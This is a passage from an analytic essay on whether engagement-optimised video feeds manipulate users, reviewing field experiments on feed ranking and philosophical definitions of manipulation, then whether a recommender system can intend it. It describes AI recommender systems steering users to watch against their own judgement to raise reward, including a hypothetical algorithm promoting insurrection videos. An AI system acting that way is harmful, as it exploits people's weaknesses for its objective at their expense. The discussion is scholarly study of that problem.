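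The closest real counterpart to the random-feed baseline is an experiment in India, reported in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025). It replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform and compared them with 6 million others. Over a month, the users with random feeds spent 35 per cent less time on the platform and saw 27 per cent fewer "toxic" posts, meaning posts that attacked India's Muslim minority. But they became 18 per cent more likely to share each toxic post they did see, whereas one might expect the opposite if the personalised feed had been sustaining a taste for such posts. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and it was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

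Kalra concludes that users' behaviour is largely "immalleable". But a month may be too short to undo a taste that took years to form. The users who had seen the most toxic posts also reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found more toxic posts. Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1 per cent cuts sharing by only 0.16 per cent, but this figure comes from a model that assumes tastes are fixed, so it can't be used as evidence that tastes are fixed.

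### Small changes in political opinion

Most of the other field evidence is about political opinions. These are only a rough proxy for tastes, because someone can change her mind about a war without wanting to watch more videos about it.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. For some participants in the first three experiments, three in four recommendations shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but had no detectable polarising effect on their views about gun control or the minimum wage. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no detectable polarising effect either. Each session lasted half an hour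 at most, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure.

Longer experiments have found some change in users' attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to re-rank or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Most of the five alternative rankings they tested were designed to reduce hostility between the parties. Across 9,386 people, the five rankings reduced it by an average of 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension didn't work on phone apps, so participants who also used those saw the new rankings only part of the time.

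In an earlier experiment on X with 1,256 users, seeing more hostile political posts made people feel colder toward the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* calls the effect considerable, equal to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Stray and colleagues put it at 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Both descriptions are accurate because these feelings ordinarily change slowly.

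The strongest evidence of a lasting influence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching chronological-feed users to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the median user to about the 55th percentile. They also began to follow a larger number of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it changed neither their views nor how many conservative activists they followed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change in either group.

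This asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers switched the algorithm off. People kept following the accounts they had found through it, so part of its influence remained. The groups may also have differed to begin with, since those on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default.

Choosing to follow an account is the closest these experiments come to showing a new taste. But X's algorithm may equally have introduced people to activists they would always have liked. The result also doesn't show that the system was exploiting its influence in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. It promoted conservative posts and some readers were persuaded, which could happen whether or not persuading them made them spend more time on X.

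The simulations show much larger effects than anyone has observed in real users. In the simulations, a long-horizon system drastically changes users' tastes because changed users are more profitable. Field experiments have found small shifts in opinion and some new follows, along with several null results. None of these experiments compares a myopic system with a long-horizon one, or tests whether users come to want what is most profitable to show them, so the stronger form of premise 4 remains unproven for deployed systems. The weaker form, which concerns impulses users already have, doesn't depend on the stronger one.

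The experiments on X and the Indian platform also studied existing users. If the first months of use matter most, as the asymmetry on X suggests they might, a recommender system would most change the tastes of people opening their first account, many of them teenagers.

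## Whether serving impulses fits the main definitions of manipulation

If the weaker form of premise 4 is true, the app kept the woman awake by serving impulses she already had. Premise 5 adds that influencing people in this way for one's own ends is manipulation. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks which of eight cases are manipulative. The first is a video feed that uses artificial intelligence to maximise engagement, and some of its users seem to become addicted. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that could settle such cases, but the definitions differ on whether the woman's ninety minutes on the app involved manipulation.

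### How much a user has to know

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which its target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their version of this view especially influential. They add that online manipulation must also exploit vulnerabilities in how people make decisions.

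The woman knows that software picks her clips and that the company wants her to stay. She doesn't know why it showed her a family quarrel after a recipe at 11.40, and she couldn't easily find out. Even the company's engineers might struggle to explain the choice. The session wasn't manipulation if knowing the app's aim is enough to make its influence open, but it may have been if she also has to know how the app pursues that aim.

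The definition seems to require the fuller knowledge, because it depends on whether the user could understand what was affecting her decision. But if it required too much understanding, nearly all influence would count as manipulation. Few readers could explain how a novelist keeps them up, and few customers know how much the smell of bread affects them. A defender of the view can reply that a reader could spot a cliffhanger if she looked for one, whereas a user can't find out why the app chose a clip by looking harder at it. On this reading, disclosure matters a great deal. X, which has published code, would have a slightly better defence than a company that has published none, though the code doesn't reveal what the trained model predicts about any particular user.

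The vulnerability condition narrows the view. In the chips model, a clip can keep a user watching because she still wants more or because it is moreish. Only moreishness plausibly exploits a weakness in how she decides. The system can exploit that weakness without representing it. If it learns that she watches longest when it shows her clips of quarrels after eleven at night, it may be using her tiredness even though nobody at the company knows she is tired. So on this view, premise 5 applies only where the evidence for premise 4 is good.

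Alan Strudler proposed a related condition in 2005. He thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour as intended only because she is unaware of the chain. One way to test for this is to tell people what is happening and see whether they stop. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, report that one of them has installed screen-time warnings but happily clicks past them and keeps scrolling through Twitter and Instagram. As an editor of that book, this person presumably knows about online manipulation. Participants in the 2020 screen-time experiment also predicted their own use fairly well, and most of them still set limits. Ignorance doesn't seem to keep such people watching, so their use doesn't meet Strudler's condition, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation does.

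### Manipulation in the open

Moti Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, offers a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden from its target. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding his reasons. After a stressful event, Wilson starts drinking again, misses days of work and loses the promotion. Gorin thinks Adams manipulated her, even though he told her nothing false and she knew his aim.

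In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk adds the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She also knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away from Twitter more resentful of the media and the left.

Wilson's case is closer to that of the ninety minutes, because Adams tempts Wilson to do something she has resolved not to do. But Adams gains only if Wilson acts against her own judgement, whereas a platform owner earns just as much from a viewer who is glad to be watching. In Marianne's case, Klenk accuses the radicals who write the posts of manipulation and leaves open whether the algorithm also manipulates her. If Klenk and Gorin are right, manipulation needn't involve hiding anything, but it doesn't follow that the woman's feed manipulated her.

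One could also insist that Adams tempted and harmed Wilson without manipulating her. This is partly a dispute about how to use a word, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that philosophers' intuitions about such cases may not be widely shared. In his own paper, Klenk therefore gives an argument that doesn't rest on examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, the same conduct stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, so whether the app manipulated the woman could depend on whether she had read an article about feeds the week before. Klenk thinks it should depend on what the manipulator does. He also worries that the hidden-influence view leads people to blame those who could have seen through the trick, and leads governments to educate the public rather than regulate companies.

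A defender could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. A lucky discovery would then make no difference, but Adams would still not be a manipulator, because he doesn't try to hide anything.

Dropping the requirement that manipulation be hidden also creates a problem, which Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. If the woman sees how the app is influencing her and willingly goes along, it is hard to say what anyone has done wrong. If she doesn't go along willingly, the influence begins to look like coercion. Anyone who counts open temptation as manipulation has to show how it can be wrong without being coercion.

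### Attention to the wrong things

Trickery accounts treat deception as one example of a broader kind of influence. In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that matters less for the choice at hand. Anne Barnhill accepts the core of this account, according to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. In her version, manipulation directly influences someone so that they fall short of such ideals in ways typically not in their self-interest.

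The ideal of attention fits the woman's case rather well, even if she had no false beliefs that evening. Each time a clip ends, she faces a small choice about whether to keep watching. What is in the next clip matters less to that choice than the time and her plans for the morning, but the clip fills the screen before she has thought about either. Someone who sits down to a two-hour film has already chosen how to spend two hours, even if the film then makes them forget the time. The feed gives the woman a new choice every two minutes and distracts her while she makes it.

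Trickery accounts differ over whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 view uses the manipulator's own. On that view, a system's owner who sincerely believes that people watch what they value isn't a manipulator, because he isn't trying to misdirect anyone by his own standards. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which could count that owner as a manipulator whatever he believes. But applying an objective standard requires someone to decide how much attention a tired adult ought to pay to when she has to get up.

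Critics can easily mistake their own tastes for an objective standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's complaint about a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. A critic of feeds can reduce this risk by using the woman's own considered preference as the standard.

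Claudia Mills's definition covers fewer cases. She thinks a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. An oversold title fits this description, but a clip that delivers what its title promises does not, even if it is hard to stop watching. If Mills is right, an owner could remove the manipulation by removing the clickbait, even though the woman might still be watching at midnight.

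Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulators can also wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. This seems to fit someone who has spent a long evening scrolling in bed. However, Cholbi relies on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, and it has done poorly in large replication studies.

A different objection is that manipulators sometimes give people good reasons. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), a man plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving his victim sensible advice and sound arguments, but he leaves the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her throughout, although everything he told her was true and useful. An owner could similarly show a new user excellent clips for a month to get her into the habit of opening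 the app. If Gorin is right, manipulation could begin while the user is still getting what she wants. The charge would then cover hours she was glad to have spent, which the five premises leave out.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that manipulators make people violate norms only as a side effect of getting what they want. This seems true of most platform owners, who presumably don't care whether the woman has something better to do.

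### Pressure without a penalty

Nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail don't obviously trick anyone, so some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug, but takes it because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

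Leaving the app meant only that the woman missed the next clip. Joel Feinberg's scale of influences also lists enticement separately from manipulation and places it further from coercion. So the pressure account doesn't support premise 5 in her case. It might if the app notified her that she was about to lose a long streak of daily visits, or that her friends were wondering where she was. Students' fear of missing out is also a kind of pressure, but it doesn't come mainly from the ranking of their feeds.

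In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed a broader definition, under which manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. A platform owner who expects people to have trouble stopping, and chooses clips accordingly, would fit it. But the definition might also cover a baker who expects people to have trouble walking past fresh bread. It also leaves unclear why deceiving people and playing on a weakness should both count as manipulation.

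### Whether the feed responds to her reasons

A common account defines manipulation, in all its forms, as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, replies that harmless influences often bypass reason too. People smile at a clerk to get better service and dress well for job interviews, and normally nobody calls this manipulative.

Sunstein's working definition has a similar problem. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect someone's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Starting the next clip automatically may count as manipulation on this definition, because it removes a moment in which the woman could have reflected, but then a radio station that plays one song after another without asking may count too. Klenk objected to an earlier version of the definition on the grounds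 that many influences aren't meant to engage reflection and still aren't manipulative. The definition therefore needs to specify when a person is owed a chance to reflect.

Gorin describes a case that shows more clearly what subverting reason could mean. A man and a woman are on their way to a play when he deliberately triggers her compulsive tendency to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the play. He made her unable to stick to her decision to go. The woman in bed also failed to keep to her plan, but she has a taste for clips rather than a compulsion to watch them, and the app didn't have to disable her judgement to keep her watching.

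Gorin doesn't think manipulation has to subvert reason. He later described it as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". One way to apply this is to ask whether the influence would change if the target's reasons changed. A friend recommending clips to the woman would stop if he heard she had an early train. A feed tuned for time spent would carry on, unless the train made her likely to watch for less time. For the first five clips, the feed happens to match what she has reason to do. After that, she has a reason to stop, but that doesn't affect what the feed shows her.

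The feed's selection therefore fails to track her reasons, but under Gorin's definition the failure must also be deliberate. An engineer who chose watch time because he thought it measured value didn't deliberately ignore users' reasons. It is harder to say the same of an owner who has read his own company's research on problematic use and keeps the metric anyway.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account requires still more of the manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. If a language app keeps the woman at a course she has resolved to finish by making her anxious about losing her streak, she does what she has reason to do, but out of anxiety. Renzo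 could therefore call this manipulation even though it helps her. The video app is a harder case for him, because its owner wants her time and may not care whether she has reason to give it, which isn't the same as wanting her to fall short. On Klenk's indifference view, by contrast, that lack of care is what makes influence manipulative.

Each of these accounts needs a standard for which reasons count. If the relevant reasons depend on what is good for her, she should have gone to sleep, but if they depend on what she most wanted at 11.40, she may have had good reason to watch another clip. A critic can appeal to her considered preferences, which Premise 3 already uses, but would then have to explain why what she would want on reflection gives her reasons that what she wants in the moment does not.

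### Temptation as a mistake

Noggle's later work deals most directly with temptation. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against her own judgement of what is best. For example, a father who thinks his son shouldn't have a new phone may buy one just to stop the nagging. Trickery causes a faulty mental state and pressure causes an akratic choice, and Noggle counts both as mistakes. In his 2025 book he calls this the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake.

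Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, offers a way out of Klenk's dilemma. Someone who acts akratically acts voluntarily, so nobody has coerced her, but she still has a complaint because she did what she judged she shouldn't. The philosopher Karyn Freedman describes akrasia as a failure of control rather than an absence of it. On this account, it is no defence that the woman could have closed the app, because if she couldn't have, her choice would have been compulsive rather than akratic.

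Whether she made a mistake of this kind depends on what she was thinking. Suppose that after forty minutes she thinks, "I should stop", but lets the next clip play. She is acting against her own judgment, and if the app tempted her to do so, it induced the mistake.

Suppose instead that she never considers whether to stop watching. She then goes against a judgement she made earlier, but not obviously against one she holds while she is watching. This is what usually happens with moreish clips, which keep people watching without their deciding to. To count this as a mistake, Noggle may have to appeal to the ideal of attention and say that she should have been thinking about the time.

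A user who meant to stop watching might also reconsider and decide that another hour is worth being tired the next morning. If she has weighed it up properly, she makes no mistake, even if she later regrets it. If a clip made the hour look better than it was, her new judgement may be faulty, and the app may have misled her without overcoming her will.

Engagement logs can't distinguish these possibilities, and records of snoozed time limits help only a little. Someone who snoozes a limit she set herself is more likely to be showing akrasia (acting against her own better judgment) than someone who lets the next clip autoplay, but she may have had a good reason to change her plan.

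The account applies differently to three viewers who resemble Frankfurt's three addicts. The unwilling viewer acts against her judgement, but the glad viewer doesn't, so the app manipulates the glad viewer only if it has given her some faulty belief or emotion. The viewer who never asks which of her desires she should act on is the hardest to classify, because she may have no judgement to act against. The hidden-influence view doesn't separate the three, because the feed's influence is equally hidden from all of them.

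Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia, and Noggle accepts in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the claim may not be convincing. For example, the patient with the disapproving doctor may reasonably judge that staying on good terms with her is worth taking a drug he doesn't think he needs. If so, she has put pressure on him without causing an akratic choice, and Noggle must either find some other mistake or say that she didn't manipulate him. This is a bigger problem for the claim that Noggle's account covers all manipulation than for the argument about feeds, which requires only that inducing an akratic choice is one way of manipulating people.

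The baker still poses a problem for the narrower claim. If the smell of bread leads a dieter to buy a roll she has sworn off, the baker's influence has worked through an akratic choice. Noggle's 2020 definition helps because it defines manipulation as an *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake. The baker is trying to sell bread, and most of his customers make no mistake in buying it. A platform owner can say the same about most of his viewers, but not if he has learned which clips hold people who want to stop and favours those clips for that reason.

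Cohen has also questioned whether what is bad about mistakes can explain why manipulation is wrong. People make mistakes all the time, but being manipulated often feels like a violation. This is relevant to whether the owner wronged the woman.

### A matter of degree

Perhaps no definition covers every case. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is associated with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen, who developed this idea in a 2025 theory, thinks an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles clear examples of manipulation, and that calling it manipulation involves seeing it as operating a person like a machine.

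The woman's ninety-minute session had several of the features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as important on his view. The app exploited a psychological vulnerability if its clips made her want to keep watching. Its workings weren't transparent. The session had effects she didn't want, and the app "got into her head" at least in the sense that it used predictions about how she would respond. It is less clear whether anyone intended to operate her like a machine.

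Another of Cohen's features is how far an influence departs from what people expect in the situation. Most people now expect a video app to try to keep them watching, which makes the feed less manipulative on this count. That may be a weakness in the theory, because a practice could become less manipulative just by becoming more common. Cohen could reply that this is only one feature among several, and that expectations do matter in some cases. For example, dressing up for an interview is less manipulative because interviewers expect it.

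Cohen lists "invoking temptations" among the ways to manipulate people, and he says that much website design is an attempt to manipulate users into staying as long as possible. In the same chapter, he also counts it as manipulation to set one's own alarm clock ten minutes fast or to greet a grouchy landlord with a big smile, and he doesn't think manipulation is typically bad. His view therefore seems to support premise 5 strongly, but calling the feed manipulative in his sense is a much milder accusation than most critics intend.

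A theory without a sharp boundary can't settle borderline cases, and people who agree on all the features of a feed may still disagree about what to call it. Jongepier and Klenk think the concept is still useful. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that geologists study mountains without knowing exactly where hills end. They also note that if cases of manipulation have no feature in common, there can't be a single moral reason against all of them.

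### Asking what is wrong without the word

Some philosophers think a critic doesn't need premise 5. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, and then asking whether that feature is objectionable. For the woman's app, the feature might be that it works best when she is tired, that it relies on a record she can't inspect, or that its owner profits from hours she would rather not have spent. Someone could object to one of these and not the others, and each would need a different remedy. For example, the owner could address the first by not recommending clips after eleven, and the second by showing her the record.

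Sophie Gibert went further in 2023, arguing that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If someone lies to get a signature, for example, the victim may have a right not to be lied to, and calling the lie manipulative adds no further wrong. But every case of wrongful manipulation must then infringe a right that people have independent grounds to accept, and it isn't obvious what that right would be for the woman's ninety minutes on the app. She opened it herself, and nobody took anything she owned or broke a promise to her. A right that others not profit from one's weakness of will would also count against bars, bakeries and many chocolate sellers.

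Either approach would let a critic skip the dispute over definitions, but he would lose a common explanation of what is wrong with social media, which is that it is manipulative. He would then need another explanation, and he would have to show that it applies to this app in particular and not to everything that is hard to resist.

### How the verdicts differ

The accounts give these verdicts on the woman's session, assuming that the selection of clips helped to keep her up:

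| Account | Was it manipulation? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Possibly | Whether knowing the app's aim is enough to make its influence open, and whether the clips exploited a vulnerability |
| Trickery, as misdirected attention | Probably, by an objective standard | Whether the clips drew her attention away from what mattered, and who sets the standard |
| Trickery, as bad reasons disguised as good | Only for misleading clips | Whether titles and previews matched the clips |
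| Pressure | No | Whether leaving would have cost her anything |
| Failure to track reasons | Possibly | Whether the owner deliberately ignored her reasons for stopping |
| Interference with reasons | Probably not | Whether the owner meant her to fall short |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes, if the app tempted her to act against her own judgement | What she was thinking as each clip began, and what the owner was trying to do |
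| Cluster of features | To some degree | How many of the features the session had, and how strongly |

Under most of these definitions, serving someone's impulses for profit isn't enough to count as manipulation. Premise 5 would be more defensible as the claim that an owner manipulates a user if he deliberately keeps her watching against her own judgement or keeps her from using that judgement. This excludes the glad viewer and most of the baker's customers. It covers the woman in bed only if her evening went as the critics suppose and the owner intended that effect.

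## Whether manipulation requires intent, and whose intent it would be

If manipulation requires deliberately keeping a user watching against her own judgement, a platform's owner can reply that nobody at the company meant to do that. He can say that the engineers wanted people to like the app, the executives wanted it to grow, and the software that picked the clips had no intentions. Some critics accept part of this reply. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the mismatch between what platforms optimise and what people value as "functional, not intended", because the systems work as designed but optimise the wrong signals.

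The reply fails if manipulation doesn't require an intention to manipulate. It also fails if somebody did intend to manipulate users, so it matters who the manipulator is supposed to be.

### Four possible manipulators

The system's owner sets its goal and collects the revenue. Critics often quote Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said he and his colleagues knew they were creating something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk repeats the remark in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) but thinks that what anyone at the company intended is only tenuously connected to what happens to a particular user.

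The designers turn the owner's goal into metrics, features and weights. Many designers may sincerely believe that people watch what they value. The system, rather than any designer, then picks each clip.

The creators of the clips also compete for attention. Klenk suggests that someone who chooses a cruder or more controversial picture because it gets more clicks may be acting manipulatively without any ill will. But a creator can be held responsible for a misleading title, and hardly for the ninety minutes the woman spent watching, because the 45 clips she watched may have come from 40 creators, none of whom knew that she was tired or what she would see next.

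### The indifference view

On Klenk's account, someone acts manipulatively if and only if he meets two conditions:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. He disregards whether that method shows her whatever reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this "careless" influence. He later changed the word to "indifferent" because people took "careless" to mean lazy, and manipulators often plan with great care. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

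The second condition concerns why the influencer chose the method. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments, but only because she thinks arguments will win the election. He counts her as a manipulator, even though the voters learn what reasons they have. Someone who tries to show people their reasons and fails is not a manipulator.

An owner who tests ten rankings and keeps whichever raises time spent the most is trying to get people to watch for longer, so he meets the first condition. Because the test measures only minutes, he would have kept the same ranking whether it helped people find things worth watching or just made it harder to stop. He therefore meets the second condition too, even if he wishes his users well and has never thought about their weaknesses.

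This makes the charge easy to prove, perhaps too easy. In the earlier comparison of three owners, the well-meaning one wanted to maximise welfare but could measure only time. He cares whether users have reasons to watch, but Klenk's condition is about *showing* them those reasons. Klenk counts someone who nudges people for their own good as a manipulator if he chooses the nudge only because it works. The well-meaning owner therefore probably counts as one, and so might an owner who maximises welfare by recommending whatever is good for people. If so, Klenk's view counts both the owner whom critics accuse and the one they would prefer as manipulators.

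A defender could reply that a good feed does reveal reasons. An honest title and preview show the woman why she might want to watch a clip, whereas a clip that starts automatically does not. This reply seems promising, but Klenk himself says that more work is needed on what it takes to reveal reasons to someone.

### Background music and distracted toddlers

On the indifference view, a shopkeeper manipulates customers by playing slow music so that they linger and buy more, without caring that the music gives them no reason to buy. A father also manipulates his two-year-old, on this view, when he waves a toy so that she forgets about the sweets by the till. He has excellent reasons for not buying sweets, but he doesn't try to show them to her.

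Klenk accepts this kind of result. He says that his view gives us reason to see very many economic interactions as manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He replies that manipulation, as he defines it, isn't always wrong, and he suspects that it is often permissible, for example when parents deal with young children. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), Klenk adds that facts about the target, such as how vulnerable she is, can affect how bad a manipulative act is but not whether it is manipulative.

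The reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for a critic of recommender systems. It makes premise 5, that influencing people through their impulses for one's own ends is manipulation, much easier to defend, but it also extends the charge to the first five clips, which the woman was glad to watch. The owner could readily admit to manipulation and point out that any shop with a playlist is guilty of it too. The critic would then have to explain why the feed is worse. Perhaps it is worse because it adapts to one tired person, who loses a night's sleep, while the playlist is the same for everyone and takes up a few minutes of a customer's time. Once the critic has given that explanation, it isn't clear how much the word "manipulation" adds.

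Marcia Baron's account is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that manipulation can involve just "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. Recklessness usually means knowingly running a serious risk without a good enough reason. If Baron means it in that sense, the shopkeeper is probably innocent because he risks very little, and the father is innocent because he has a good reason. The app's owner is reckless only if his ranking may well be working against people's judgement and he has some idea that it may. The evidence about overuse therefore matters on Baron's account, whereas on Klenk's an owner could manipulate people even if nobody overused anything.

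Baron also thinks that manipulators need not be aware of their intention. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and though Joan never consciously intends this, it still seems fair to call her gifts manipulative. If Manne is right, an executive's sincere testimony that he only wanted to create value doesn't settle whether he manipulated anyone. The testimony still carries some weight, because Joan has a hidden motive by stipulation, whereas a critic would have to find one in the executive.

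### What a recommender system could intend

An owner could run a system that behaves manipulatively without intending to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that steers people into a very long video series. People then keep watching because of the hours they have already put in, although nobody designed the system to exploit that.

The paper describes four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can differ:

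- **Incentive:** influencing people in a certain way increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts on that incentive reliably, as part of something like a plan.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off. On one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

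Carroll and colleagues don't combine these dimensions into a definition, because each one raises problems. A definition that required harm, for example, would force someone to decide which changes in a person are harmful. They think manipulation probably has to be covert. Klenk's examples of open manipulation are meant to refute that view.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad. A system trying out recommendations at random might once happen on a harmful one that raised its reward, and this would look more like an accident than manipulation. But including intent requires a notion of intent that can apply to software. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This functional notion concerns what the system does and implies nothing about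 whether it has a mind.

Henry Ashton, one of the four researchers, has given a more exact definition of intent. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

The woman's app might meet all four conditions when it shows her a clip of a family quarrel at 11.40. It could have shown any of 500 clips, it records whether she watches, it predicts that she probably will, and its score rises if she does. In this sense, it intends her to watch the quarrel.

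It doesn't follow that the app intends a user to watch *against her own judgement*. If the log doesn't record her judgement, the system can't detect whether she is watching against it, so it fails the second condition. It would come closer if the owner asked users each night whether they had meant to stop earlier, then trained the system to find clips that kept the people who said yes watching. Better information about users could therefore make a system more capable of manipulation in the functional sense.

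Measuring functional intent is much harder than defining it. Researchers would need to know what the system predicts and what counts as a benefit to it, but many systems have no explicit model of the world to inspect. Carroll and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to measure intent or on how much of it would be enough. Outsiders rarely get access to commercial recommender systems, and a company that found manipulation in its own system would have good reason not to disclose it.

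Another approach, which Carroll and colleagues take from work by Kenton and others, avoids some of these problems by looking at how a system adapts. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to affect the world differently. If quarrels stopped keeping people awake, a trained model that nobody updated would go on recommending them. The larger process of retraining, testing and launching would drop them within weeks, so it counts as an agent. But employees run much of that process, which makes it hard to blame the software alone.

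### Whether machines can manipulate at all

Some philosophers think manipulation requires a kind of intention that software lacks. On that view, the app can't manipulate anyone, though its owner might use it to manipulate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Nyholm takes the middle position that technologies can exert "manipulation-like" influence.

In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time. After some training, the algorithm shows videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, to users of all kinds. Some viewers find the videos repulsive but can't look away. The engineer didn't foresee this, so it seems wrong to call him the manipulator, but the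 viewers still seem to have been manipulated.

Pepp and her colleagues propose a definition of manipulation that does not require intention. On their definition, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses rational decision-making and its tendency to do so partly explains why it is there. They add the second condition because the first alone would include too much. For example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger resembling the former partner he used to drink with and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reason but has not manipulated him, because he would look the same whatever effect his face had on Daniel. The algorithm does meet the second condition, since it shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to.

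The condition works quite well for features that companies select by experiment. Suppose a new feature in the woman's app adds four minutes of use a day, and users want one of those minutes but would rather not spend the other three. The owner launches the feature because of the four minutes, so the three unwanted ones are part of the reason it exists. If users had wanted all four, the feature would not be manipulative on this account. On Klenk's account, whether users wanted the minutes makes no difference, because the owner would have launched the feature either way.

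Klenk also allows for influence without intention. He says a system's function of keeping people engaged can take the place of an aim. YouTube's "watch next" feature then fits his definition, since nothing in its selection serves to reveal reasons. He once argued that machines are manipulative by nature because they can't care about anyone's reasons, but he is now unsure whether that inability makes them manipulative or puts them outside the category. The doubt seems reasonable, since a falling rock doesn't care about anyone's reasons either, and indifference seems to require the ability to care.

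He has also suggested that a person can be manipulated without a manipulator, if an injustice explains her behaviour in the right way. This usefully shifts the question from what the app is to what it did to the woman, but we then have to identify the injustice. If the app violated no right of hers, she wasn't manipulated in this sense, even if she had a bad evening.

### Dividing the responsibility

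Calling the software a manipulator wouldn't excuse the company. Pepp and her colleagues conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making the systems safe.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing the responsibility by separating a machine-learning system into layers: the choice of objective, the training, the deployment, the use, and the care that people take once it is running. Somebody makes deliberate choices at each layer. He compares the process to a child's upbringing, which parents and teachers both shape. He uses a die to show how responsibility depends on how specific someone's intention was. A manufacturer who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land. One who makes an ordinary die doesn't know which number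 will come up, but he chose the six faces and can work out how often the same number will come up five times in a row. If five in a row would hurt somebody, the manufacturer has to answer for that risk.

Nobody chose to show the woman a family quarrel at 11.40, but the owner and the designers chose a process that made such evenings likely. Hilbert divides responsibility for feeds that maximise engagement between the company, which could warn people and offer less addictive designs, and the adults who use the feeds.

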